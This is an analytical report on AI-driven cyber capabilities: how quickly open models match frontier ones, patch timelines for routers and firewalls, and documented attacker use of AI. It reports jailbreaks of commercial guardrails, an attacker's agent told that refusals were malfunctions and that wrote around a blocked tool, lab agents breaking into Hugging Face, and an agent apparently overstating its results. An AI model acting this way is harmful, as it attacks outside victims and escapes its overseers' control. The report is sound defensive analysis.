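On some tests, OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in less than a month. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI dates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to the same month, so at most 23 days separated them. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reports that this gap is within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

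Results on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, are less clear. In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance up to about a quarter of the time. However, the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before. AISI points out that a model can improve greatly between versions without a new release, so announcement dates don't always reflect all of a lab's progress.

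Anthropic's lead in writing exploits lasted longer. In May, Mythos Preview was still the only model to achieve code execution on ExploitBench without a proprietary harness. Z.ai's figures from August put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, within two points of Anthropic's Fable 5 on that test. OpenAI had caught up after roughly three months, and perhaps sooner. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.5-Cyber already outperformed Mythos 5 on "key benchmarks", but did not name them.

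### How other developers catch up

Most of GPT-5.5's ability must have come from OpenAI's own progress, because Anthropic had announced its model at most three weeks earlier, which left too little time to copy it. General skill in coding and reasoning probably accounts for much of that ability, because an agent that can understand a large program, form a hypothesis and test it can also look for flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's score on hacking exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% three months later with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model made for programming. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from practice on security tasks.

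The further training that turned GLM-5.2's base model into GLM-5.3 included security tasks. baeke.info (2026) describes this training as a month of scaling up, and it was enough for the model to produce complete exploits on ExploitBench. A trailing lab that already has a good base model can therefore catch up without training another one.

Even so, GLM-5.3's improvement in coding may have contributed more to its cyber capabilities than its training on security tasks did. Its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a general test of agents, rose from 4.6 to 28.3 over the same period, and Z.ai's announcement describes its cyber capabilities as "emergent", according to *GLM-5.3*.

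A lab can also lose its lead through distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the stronger model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but could not complete an exploit on ExploitBench. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so Fable's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit code.

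This is The Decoder's interpretation, not a finding by AISI or CAISI. It is weak evidence of distillation, because any model with little training in exploit writing would show the same pattern. A similar allegation about GLM-5.2 is also unproven. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested the model may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If The Decoder is right about the filters, though, then besides stopping individual attackers, they force any rival that wants the blocked skill to develop it itself.

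Published methods make that easier. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with slime, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Any developer with enough GPUs can use slime. Developers could also train models on public exploit tests that software can grade.

Some claims of catching up are weaker than they sound. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, has a headline announcing that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos, but the article reports a test by the security company Semgrep that covered one type of web flaw. Semgrep compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, not Mythos. On a measure that combines precision and recall, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Claude Code scored 32% to 37%. CAISI's broader tests put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. Semgrep's result is a poor basis for Sivesind's conclusion that attackers had comparable abilities within six weeks of a warning from Anthropic's chief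 executive in May.

### Attempts to keep control

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, was invitation-only. Cheng and colleagues say the model's ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons for this caution. Sivesind reports that the programme grew to about 200 organisations, including Cisco, which makes routers and firewalls. By late May, these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Sivesind's list of partners is incomplete and does not include D-Link, Tenda or TP-Link, whose routers appear in many firmware studies.

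The partners' access also depended on the US government. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with guardrails that pass risky security requests to a safer model. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to disable both Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for every user, citing a reported way round the guardrails. About two weeks after that, the department allowed Mythos 5 back, but only for about 100 US organisations. Defenders who relied on it lost those two weeks from their head start, the time between the first restricted use of an ability and its appearance in an open model.

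OpenAI offers tiered access through its Daybreak programme. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz writes that Daybreak Blue gives defenders access to powerful models, while Daybreak Red gives offensive researchers the new cybersecurity model. Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, told Fernholz that he joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at code where he had found a flaw years before, and two hours later it reported a severe new flaw that could let attackers take over Ubuntu servers. The Debian Project fixed it.

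His case shows how useful such access can be and how little would stop someone with a valid licence and bad intentions. Lbath and colleagues grade the evidence for access controls as weak because nobody has measured their effect on misuse. A company can at least repair a closed model's guardrails. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal ways past the guardrails of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

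Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 to security partners for only two weeks before releasing the weights. According to Baptista and Chen, its safeguards include systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Once the weights are public, anyone who runs a copy can remove these safeguards or leave them out. The delay gave partners time to look for flaws, but most manufacturers need much longer than two weeks to fix one.

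### The head start minus the time to a fix

The months before an open model catches up have to cover two jobs. The manufacturer must write a fix and release it, and then owners must install it. The time left for owners is

time to install = lag − time from report to fix

For the lag, AISI's estimate is 4 to 7 months, or 120 to 210 days if a month has 30 days. For the time to a fix, Lbath and colleagues used 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws and passes them on to manufacturers. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The extremes are therefore

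120 − 119 = 1 day

210 − 96 = 114 days

The table also includes the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The most recent median in the table, 148 days, covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

| Lag | Fix after 96 days | Fix after 119 days | Fix after 148 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days (4 months) | 24 days left | 1 day left | 28 days too late |
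| 143 days (Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3) | 47 days left | 24 days left | 5 days too late |
| 210 days (7 months) | 114 days left | 91 days left | 62 days left |

These figures are mostly too generous. The medians cover only flaws that manufacturers did fix, and half of those took longer. The subtraction also holds only if somebody reports the flaw on the first day of the head start. If a Glasswing partner found a flaw 50 days after the announcement, only 93 of the 143 days remained, fewer than the shortest annual median. According to pwn.ai, XSpeeder did not respond to a report for more than seven months, so even the longest lag would have passed before it started on a fix.

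Manufacturers can fix flaws much faster. The Zero Day Initiative gives companies 120 days before it publishes, and the median fix times just below that suggest that many work to the deadline. In 2026, Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days. For reports that credited an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days. If a manufacturer took 45 days to release a fix, even the shortest lag would leave 75 days for installation.

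There is also some time to fix devices after an open model is released, because it won't find every flaw on the first day. Somebody has to point it at the right product first. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. That figure comes from a time when people did most of the searching, and it is probably far too low now. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with an LLM as public.

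### How long owners take to install a fix

A day or even a month is short compared with the time updates usually take. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which a patch for software on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. In another, covering 8.4 million vulnerable computers, half had the patch after 27 days if it installed silently, and after 41 days if users had to act. Verizon reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025.

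Suppose that updates spread at a constant rate, so that the number of unpatched devices halves every h days. The share patched after t days is then

1 − 2^(−t/h)

| Time to install | Silent updates (h = 27) | Manual updates (h = 41) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 2% |
| 24 days | 46% | 33% |
| 114 days | 95% | 85% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because some owners always take much longer than the rest. At h = 27, 90% of machines would have the patch after 90 days. The company computers in the first study took about twice as long.

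These measurements don't cover routers or firewalls, which are probably updated more slowly. A laptop shows its owner a reminder, but a home router may show that an update is available only on an administration page that the owner rarely opens. Restarting a company's firewall interrupts everyone's connection, so administrators tend to wait for a quiet night. In Sivesind's article, John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells automated maintenance for connected devices, says that owners often don't know what devices they have and seldom patch them. He has a product to sell, but his description is consistent with *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which points to fixed maintenance windows and firmware that only the manufacturer can change.

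Approval rules can delay fixes further. Wenger of Cisco told FedTech that a supplier shouldn't have to repeat the US government's full authorisation process for cloud services just to close a vulnerability. He also said agencies must first find out what equipment they have.

A flaw in a shared component takes even longer to fix, because the component's developer, the device's manufacturer and the owner have to act in turn. When Forescout published its study of ten network stacks in November, three were still under investigation, and manufacturers were still checking which of their products contained the affected code.

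Some devices will never be fixed. The company that made the access point in Forescout's study has closed, so no one will fix the seven flaws specific to that model. In Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices*, Forescout's chief executive, Barry Mainz, says organisations with equipment they can't easily patch should put containing the risk first. This means cutting the device off from the internet and from sensitive machines, or replacing it. CISA has ordered US federal agencies to replace edge devices that manufacturers no longer support. That order doesn't cover households, though OpenWrt can keep some abandoned routers up to date.

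### A fix shows attackers where the flaw is

Releasing a fix also puts at risk everyone who hasn't installed it. An attacker can compare the program before and after the update to work out which mistake it corrects. This used to take specialists days or weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in network gateways, for which a public exploit took about two weeks to appear.

In June, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how quickly six Claude models could use security fixes to find and exploit the flaws being fixed. They used 18 recent fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code in web pages. For each fix, the models received the changed lines of code and copies of the engine from before and after the change, but not the developers' test or description of the flaw. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It turned eight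 into working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and exploited two.

Firefox's developers had published the fixes a median of 19 days before the release that included them, so most exploits would have been ready before users could update. But the test used the engine by itself, and in the full browser an attacker would also have to escape the sandbox.

A second experiment, on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, is closer to working on firmware because the models had to compare compiled programs. Mythos Preview used 18 of the flaws to crash the system, for about $2,200. It used eight to go from an ordinary account to full control, for $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. No other model gained full control.

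Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Administrators who postpone updates for flaws with low ratings may therefore need to reconsider. All 21 flaws are local, so the experiment provides little evidence about breaking in over a network.

An attacker can make the same comparison with a router by downloading the manufacturer's old and new firmware. The comparison is harder because router manufacturers, unlike Microsoft, usually don't publish the names of functions in their programs. But many routers lack the memory defences that protect Windows, so the flaws are easier to exploit.

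Epoch AI repeated the idea in October with GLM-5.3. According to a Russian-language account, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model received the version number of a Firefox release and the code changes published since. It had to work out which changes were security fixes, choose flaws that would work together and build a complete attack. It succeeded on all six releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. The attack could read any file on a victim's computer once the victim visited a web page. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* puts the computing cost of individual trials at about $1,000.

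The six successful attacks were not fully independent, because GLM-5.3 escaped the sandbox each time by rediscovering the same zero-day, a flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. Published fixes therefore supplied only part of each attack. Finding a zero-day is more impressive than working from a published fix, but it makes the attacks an imperfect test of how much fixes reveal to attackers. The same approach failed on Chrome after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000.

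Anthropic got further with Chrome by giving the model more information. Kumari reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. Even less information may be enough to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw before its fix was public, knowing only roughly what it was about.

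Given these results, the 1 to 114 days are only the time before an open model might find the flaw without help. A capable attacker can start work as soon as the fix appears, which for open-source software can be before users have an update to install. OpenWrt had fixed two of the flaws from the Hacker House audit in its public development version before the audit's report arrived. A fix for OpenSSL is also public long before every router manufacturer has included it in new firmware.

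Better models also make a long patch gap more dangerous. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, and Opus 4.6 turned just one of the 18 Firefox fixes into an exploit. So before August, an attacker with an open model would probably have succeeded with few such fixes. Since GLM-5.3, the attacker's odds have been much better, although recorded attacks have not yet become noticeably faster.

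Epoch AI advises developers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and not to publish several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Manufacturers that use open-source components have little control over how fixes for those components are published, but they can release their own updates sooner.

### Who should have the strongest models

People disagree about whether restricting the best models is worth it. Counts of the reports that led to a fix help test their arguments, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Lbath and colleagues collected these counts from several programmes, including OSS-Fuzz, Project Zero and syzbot, which predate AI discovery.

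| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, a testing service built into developers' own work (within 90 days) | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, Google's team of researchers | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, another AI system | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, automated testing of the Linux kernel (within 90 days) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
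| Patch the Planet, run by the security company Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic's reports, reviewed by a security firm first | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic's reports, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW, an AI agent, on the HackerOne platform | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Small, carefully selected sets of reports did far better than bulk submissions. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in how serious and valid the reports were, so the method of reporting may not explain the difference. Many of the AI reports are also recent, so more of them may still be fixed.

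The case for restriction is that a few months of exclusive access let defenders act first. AISI calls this lag a "preparation time", and Cisco also supports giving defenders staged access before similar abilities spread. Defenders can use those months whether or not restriction slows other developers. The argument is strongest for a company like Cisco that can search its own code, since those who find a flaw can report it directly to those who repair it. Lbath and colleagues report that three companies that scanned their own code shipped many times more fixes than before.

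Few of the flaws reported to outsiders have been fixed. Anthropic's two rows add up to 629 fixes for 5,087 reports, or 12%, as of early November, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public. The head start got hundreds of flaws fixed, but most of those reported were still open when it ended. Months of access therefore help a manufacturer inside the programme much more than one that only receives its reports.

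Niels Provos, who built IronCurtain, and Saif Khan, a former designer of US export controls, argue that restriction mainly burdens defenders. In Sivesind's summary, they say that limiting American models does not slow the spread of these abilities unless there is a plan for comparable open models, and that it leaves US defenders at a disadvantage. Defenders did lose access to Mythos 5 in the June shutdown, and Justicz says OpenAI recently made Daybreak Blue less useful for finding vulnerabilities. Lawfare adds that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models. It cites an attacker who got far using vague prompts with two older models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and suggests a locally hosted Qwen 3.6 could now do the same.

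The fix rates support only part of this argument. If maintainers already leave three quarters or more of bulk reports unfixed, giving Mythos Preview to thousands more researchers would mostly add to the unfixed reports. A manufacturer without access has a stronger complaint than those researchers, because it could have searched its own firmware and repaired what it found. Wider access would probably do the most good if it started with companies that maintain widely used products, including the makers of cheap home routers.

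Others argue for open models because they help defenders excluded from the closed programmes. Z.ai says a world with open attack surfaces also needs an "open shield", and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the leading US models refused to help. AISI warns about the risks of open models but agrees that running a model privately has real benefits, because no data goes back to its developer. That would suit a router manufacturer that doesn't want to send its source code to another company.

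Defenders may lose very little by using an open model for repairs. In one test on real vulnerabilities, DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, compared with 81% to 84% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking the patches is harder, and Lbath and colleagues found less evidence that open models can do this reliably.

Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. If maintainers fix 5% to 26% of all these flaws, as in the bulk programmes, they will fix between 120 and about 620. Attackers get the same model on the same day as defenders and don't have to repair anything. An open model therefore helps defend network hardware most when a manufacturer uses it to find and fix firmware flaws before selling the device.

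## What attackers have done with AI against network devices

Attackers have used AI against network devices, but in the cases published up to late November 2026 they got in through weak passwords or flaws that already had a fix. Apparently, no public case involves an attacker taking over a router or firewall through a new flaw that the attacker's own AI had found. Most reports come from security companies, which often have to infer the use of AI from traces the attacker left.

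### Research on router firmware

The clearest sign of attackers' interest in routers comes from Google's records of how people use its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes how UNC2814, a group allegedly linked to China (SiliconANGLE, 2026), used Gemini. The group told the model to act as a senior security auditor or an expert on compiled programs, and asked for help with TP-Link firmware and with software for exchanging files between companies. In an example prompt that Google published, the user claims to have extracted a router's file system and to be searching it for remote code execution flaws that can be exploited without logging in.

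If that claim was true, someone had already unpacked the firmware and wanted help with the next stage, reading the code. Google doesn't say whether Gemini found anything, so there is strong evidence that attackers tried this but none that they succeeded.

Google saw other attackers experiment with a plug-in for Claude that contains more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports from a Chinese bug bounty platform, to give the model examples to reason from. The North Korean group APT45 sent AI models thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether proof-of-concept code worked. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

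Attackers can also use routers to hide where their traffic comes from, by relaying it through other people's connections. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up the development of software that probably manages a network of such relays. The software lists routers as a supported device type, but Google does not say that the group used AI to break into any routers.

### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

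Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, one attacker broke into more than 600 of the US company Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says the attacker spoke Russian, wanted money and used several commercial AI services.

The attacker got into FortiGate devices through management ports that owners had left open to the internet and protected with only a weak password. Amazon's investigators saw no use of FortiGate vulnerabilities. They judged that the attacker had limited technical skill and used AI in every phase of the operation to apply well-known techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*. Amazon's CJ Moses called the open ports and weak passwords "fundamental security gaps that AI helped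 an unsophisticated actor exploit at scale" (The Hacker News, 2026).

Amazon infers that AI mattered from the contrast between the attacker's limited skill and the size of the campaign. The number of firewalls alone doesn't show this, since people were trying weak passwords on thousands of devices long before chatbots existed. If Amazon is right, AI helped the attacker handle the volume of work but didn't help find flaws. Faster patches would not have protected these owners, because a fully updated firewall with an open management port and a weak password is just as easy to enter.

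### Scripts for a known flaw

In November 2026, attackers exploited a software flaw in Cisco Expressway, a gateway that connects staff outside the office to their company's calls, meetings and messages. The flaw, CVE-2026-76466, scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity and lets an attacker who can reach the device run commands as root without an account. It affects only devices set up in a cluster, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco Expressway vulnerability exploited to breach internal networks (CVE-2026-76466)* (2026). Cisco released a fix on 21 October.

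CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 20 November and gave federal agencies until the 23rd to fix it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*. A listing means that CISA considers the exploitation real, but Infobae's *Atacantes explotan una falla crítica en equipos de videollamadas de Cisco* (2026) notes that the agency has released no details of the attacks. Cisco's advisory, unchanged since October, stated that the company knew of no malicious use.

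CNews' *F6 зафиксировала первый случай эксплуатации критической уязвимости CVE-2026-76466 в Cisco Expressway* (2026) describes an attack on a Russian firm in which the attackers may have used AI. The claim about AI comes only from F6, the Moscow security company that investigated the attack. Soon after somebody published a working exploit, the attackers took over two gateways that were open to the internet and used one of them to reach two more inside the company's network. They then explored the network and looked for passwords with their own Python scripts, which they rewrote during the attack. F6 found comments and notes on corrections in the code that it considers typical of an AI assistant.

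F6 links AI to the scripts that the attackers used once they were inside, but does not claim that AI found the flaw or wrote the exploit. Some coverage goes further. According to the headline of CNews' *Опасная уязвимость в Cisco активно эксплуатируется*, the exploits were written with AI, and Infobae, citing BleepingComputer, says the attackers used an AI assistant to exploit the flaw.

F6 published its findings one day before CISA listed the flaw, and CISA may have relied on them. If so, the public evidence of exploitation comes from a single investigation. The evidence that AI helped write the code is even weaker, because people also comment their code and F6 did not identify the AI assistant.

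AI may have helped with the exploit itself in an August campaign against PaperCut's software for managing office printers. TechRadar reports that outsiders could combine two flaws in the software to run commands without logging in. The campaign began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations, according to GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic. The attacker "likely" used AI to build and test exploits and to list targets. A print server isn't network hardware, but the speed would matter just as much to the owner of an unpatched gateway.

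### A new flaw, but not in a network device

The best candidate for a flaw that criminals found with AI is in Google's May report. Google found a Python script that well-known criminals planned to use in a mass attack. The script exploited a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. Google doesn't name the tool, but it told the developers about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

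Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. The exploit script had long explanatory notes, detailed help menus and a severity score that the model seems to have made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weak evidence that it helped to find the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

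Google bases its conclusion that AI found the flaw more on the type of flaw. The developer had written a fixed exception into the program that contradicted its rules for two-factor login. Fuzzers and code scanners tend to miss such contradictions, while language models are increasingly good at spotting them by inferring what the developer meant to do. Experienced human reviewers can spot them too, so the type of flaw supports Google's conclusion but doesn't prove it.

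The flaw would also be of limited use without a valid username and password, because the exploit only removes the second login check. Notebookcheck's *Google identifies first AI-developed zero-day exploit* adds that mistakes in the exploit probably also interfered with the plan.

Attackers can also benefit from AI without using it, because defenders publish what their own systems find. Hacktron's AI research agent discovered CVE-2026-1731, a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that attackers can exploit without logging in. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that one group exploited it within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven. The attackers stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners. Google regards such cases as an early indicator and not yet an established trend,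 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

### Agents that attack with little supervision

In November, Google reported that attackers had for the first time automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop". Its investigators had found an unprotected server containing a system called exploit_agent, which uses several closed and locally run models. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an exploit.

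"Discovery" here means working out a flaw that the developer had already fixed, much as Anthropic's models did in laboratory tests on Firefox. The operator targeted web applications and seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. None of Google's findings concern routers or firewalls.

How well the system worked is also unclear. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gives no number of victims and does not establish that exploit_agent's exploits led to the thefts. The server also had ordinary tools for guessing passwords and controlling hacked websites, which could explain the thefts equally well. Help Net Security quotes a comment in the settings that calls the system a "pilot", so the operator may only have been trying it out.

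The evidence is better in a case that the security company Malbear Labs calls Operation Snowball. During a routine search, its researchers found an attacker's working folder with no password. It contained more than 70 transcripts of an AI agent's sessions, so they could read what the agent had done instead of guessing from the style of its code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that the agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services.

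The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash. Its instructions, about 78,000 characters long, described refusing a request as a malfunction. The transcripts contain no refusals. The human operator chose the part of the network to attack, put three machines off limits and otherwise wrote little more than "Go on" or "Stop". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

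The agent got in through Cisco BroadWorks, server software that telephone companies use to run calling services. BroadWorks is closer to network hardware than a website is, but it is not a router or firewall. The flaw, CVE-2026-20320, can be exploited without a login. According to Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट*, it has a severity score of 7.5 and lets an outsider read sensitive information, and Cisco had published a fix in August. The agent then used flaws from 2013 and 2020 to take over other machines.

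Much of the information about the damage comes from the agent itself. The agent reported reaching billing records and a hospital database with millions of patient records, but Malbear does not say whether it checked this with any victim. Models in laboratory tests have reported many flaws that did not exist, so an attacker's agent may well overstate its results too.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a similar campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker let DeepSeek look for targets, find their vulnerabilities, fetch exploit tools and start attacks on its own. But the attacks with a confirmed effect were the ones the attacker carried out by hand.

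Attackers can use existing frameworks instead of building such systems. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-run security tests, against banks, governments and other organisations since at least August. Google has confirmed the use of two other frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, on live targets. These tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities, but they are noisy and leave traces that make them easier to detect.

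Lbath and colleagues note that AI labs' own agents also broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, during tests in 2026. Those break-ins were containment failures rather than malicious use.

### What the totals show

Individual cases can't show how common AI use is, since most attackers don't leave their files open to the public. If AI had made new flaws much easier to find, the number of zero-days attackers use should be rising. Google counts these every month, along with all vulnerabilities it sees attackers exploit. The last row of the table is the total minus the zero-days, and consists mostly of N-days.

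| Average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exploited vulnerabilities | 10.5 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Others | 2.5 | 7 | 4.5 |

Google attributes most of the growth to N-days, and its figures support this, though only by 60% to 40%. In TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible*, Google raises the possibility that attackers are using AI to analyse updates, announcements and proof-of-concept code rather than to discover new zero-days. This explanation fits the cases above.

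The rise in zero-days depends heavily on August. An average of 11 a month over eight months means about 88 in total, and 22 of those came in August. The other seven months averaged between 9 and 10, not much more than in 2025 and only slightly above the average for 2023, when attackers used a record 100 zero-days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero‑Day Attacks on Enterprise Software Reach Record High, Google Warns*.

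Twenty-two zero-days in a month is less remarkable than it would be if they were independent of one another. One campaign may use several, and a manufacturer may disclose a batch at once. Google itself warns, in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, that such events can easily sway the monthly counts, because attackers exploit only about one in 431 disclosed vulnerabilities.

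Network devices remain a common target. In 2025, 21 of the 90 zero-days that Google tracked were in security and networking products. In 2026, about 20 of 141 exploited vulnerabilities (14%) were in edge and security appliances. These figures can't be used to identify a trend, because the 2025 figure covers only zero-days and the 2026 figure also includes N-days.

The time from disclosure to attack has not become noticeably shorter either. Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in a decade of public records. For flaws in CISA's catalogue, the median time from the CVE record to the listing has been 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022.

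This median is a poor warning sign, though. It was already so short before 2026 that it could hardly fall further, partly because attackers were using many of these flaws before they had CVE numbers. It also leaves out flaws that never reach the catalogue, and the date of a listing depends on when somebody notices an attack and tells CISA. CISA listed the Expressway flaw 30 days after Cisco's advisory. It listed the BroadWorks flaw more than two months after the advisory, and two days after Malbear published its research.

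### Why AI-found zero-days are missing from the record

AI systems can find new flaws in tests, but few attacks seem to involve flaws found by AI. This may be because defenders, who have the same models and sometimes better ones, are fixing flaws before attackers find them. If so, fixes should arrive sooner, and zero-day counts should stay flat or fall even as attackers' models improve.

There is little sign that defenders are repairing devices fast enough to explain why the expected attacks have not appeared. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month more than doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, and many of those flaws are now harder to exploit. But manufacturers are not releasing fixes noticeably faster, and most of the flaws that AI companies reported in bulk remain unfixed. Exploitation of flaws outside the zero-day count also nearly tripled.

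Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI at scale to search for new flaws. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that models may be good at known vulnerabilities but not mature enough to find significant zero-days in large numbers. That seems too pessimistic, given the flaws models have found in Chrome, OpenNDS and the Linux kernel. A simpler explanation is that attackers have had little need to search, since someone who can enter 600 firewalls through weak passwords has no reason to spend weeks looking for a new way in.

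On this view, AI should show up first in attacks on known flaws, as it has, and zero-day counts should rise once attackers have had time to work with stronger open models. Google's published counts can't yet test the second prediction because they end in August, and the weights of GLM-5.3 became public only at the end of that month. GLM-5.3 is the first open model that can write complete exploits for Chrome's V8 engine with any regularity.

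AI-assisted attacks on network devices may be happening without appearing in the record. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Notebookcheck's article that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". CVE records have no standard label for flaws found by AI, and an attacker who deletes the comments from a script removes much of the evidence that companies such as F6 rely on. Google's totals include only flaws that attackers have used, so they may omit even the criminal zero-day from its May report.

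Detection is also slow. On the day CISA listed the Expressway flaw, it listed another in VMware vCenter, which manages companies' virtual machines. A suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting that flaw for months. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. If many of 2026's attacks are still hidden, investigators in 2027 should keep finding flaws that attackers began using in 2026, and the counts for past months should grow.

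The attackers' files offer some evidence against a large hidden supply of new flaws. The server that Google found and the folder that Malbear found both held working tools that relied on flaws that already had fixes. But people who leave their files open on the internet are probably not the most capable attackers. Google expects stealthy espionage groups to use these noisy frameworks only selectively, and a group like UNC2814 would have good reason to keep a new router flaw secret and use it sparingly.

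Limited use is the most convincing explanation for criminals, because several of their operations have been exposed and all but one relied on weak passwords or known flaws. Too little is known about state operations to tell limited use from good concealment. The jump in August fits either explanation, and it could also mean that defenders noticed more of the attacks. The autumn counts should fall back to about 9 or 10 a month if the jump was a cluster of unrelated campaigns, and stay near 22 or rise further if attackers have begun using AI to find large numbers of new flaws.
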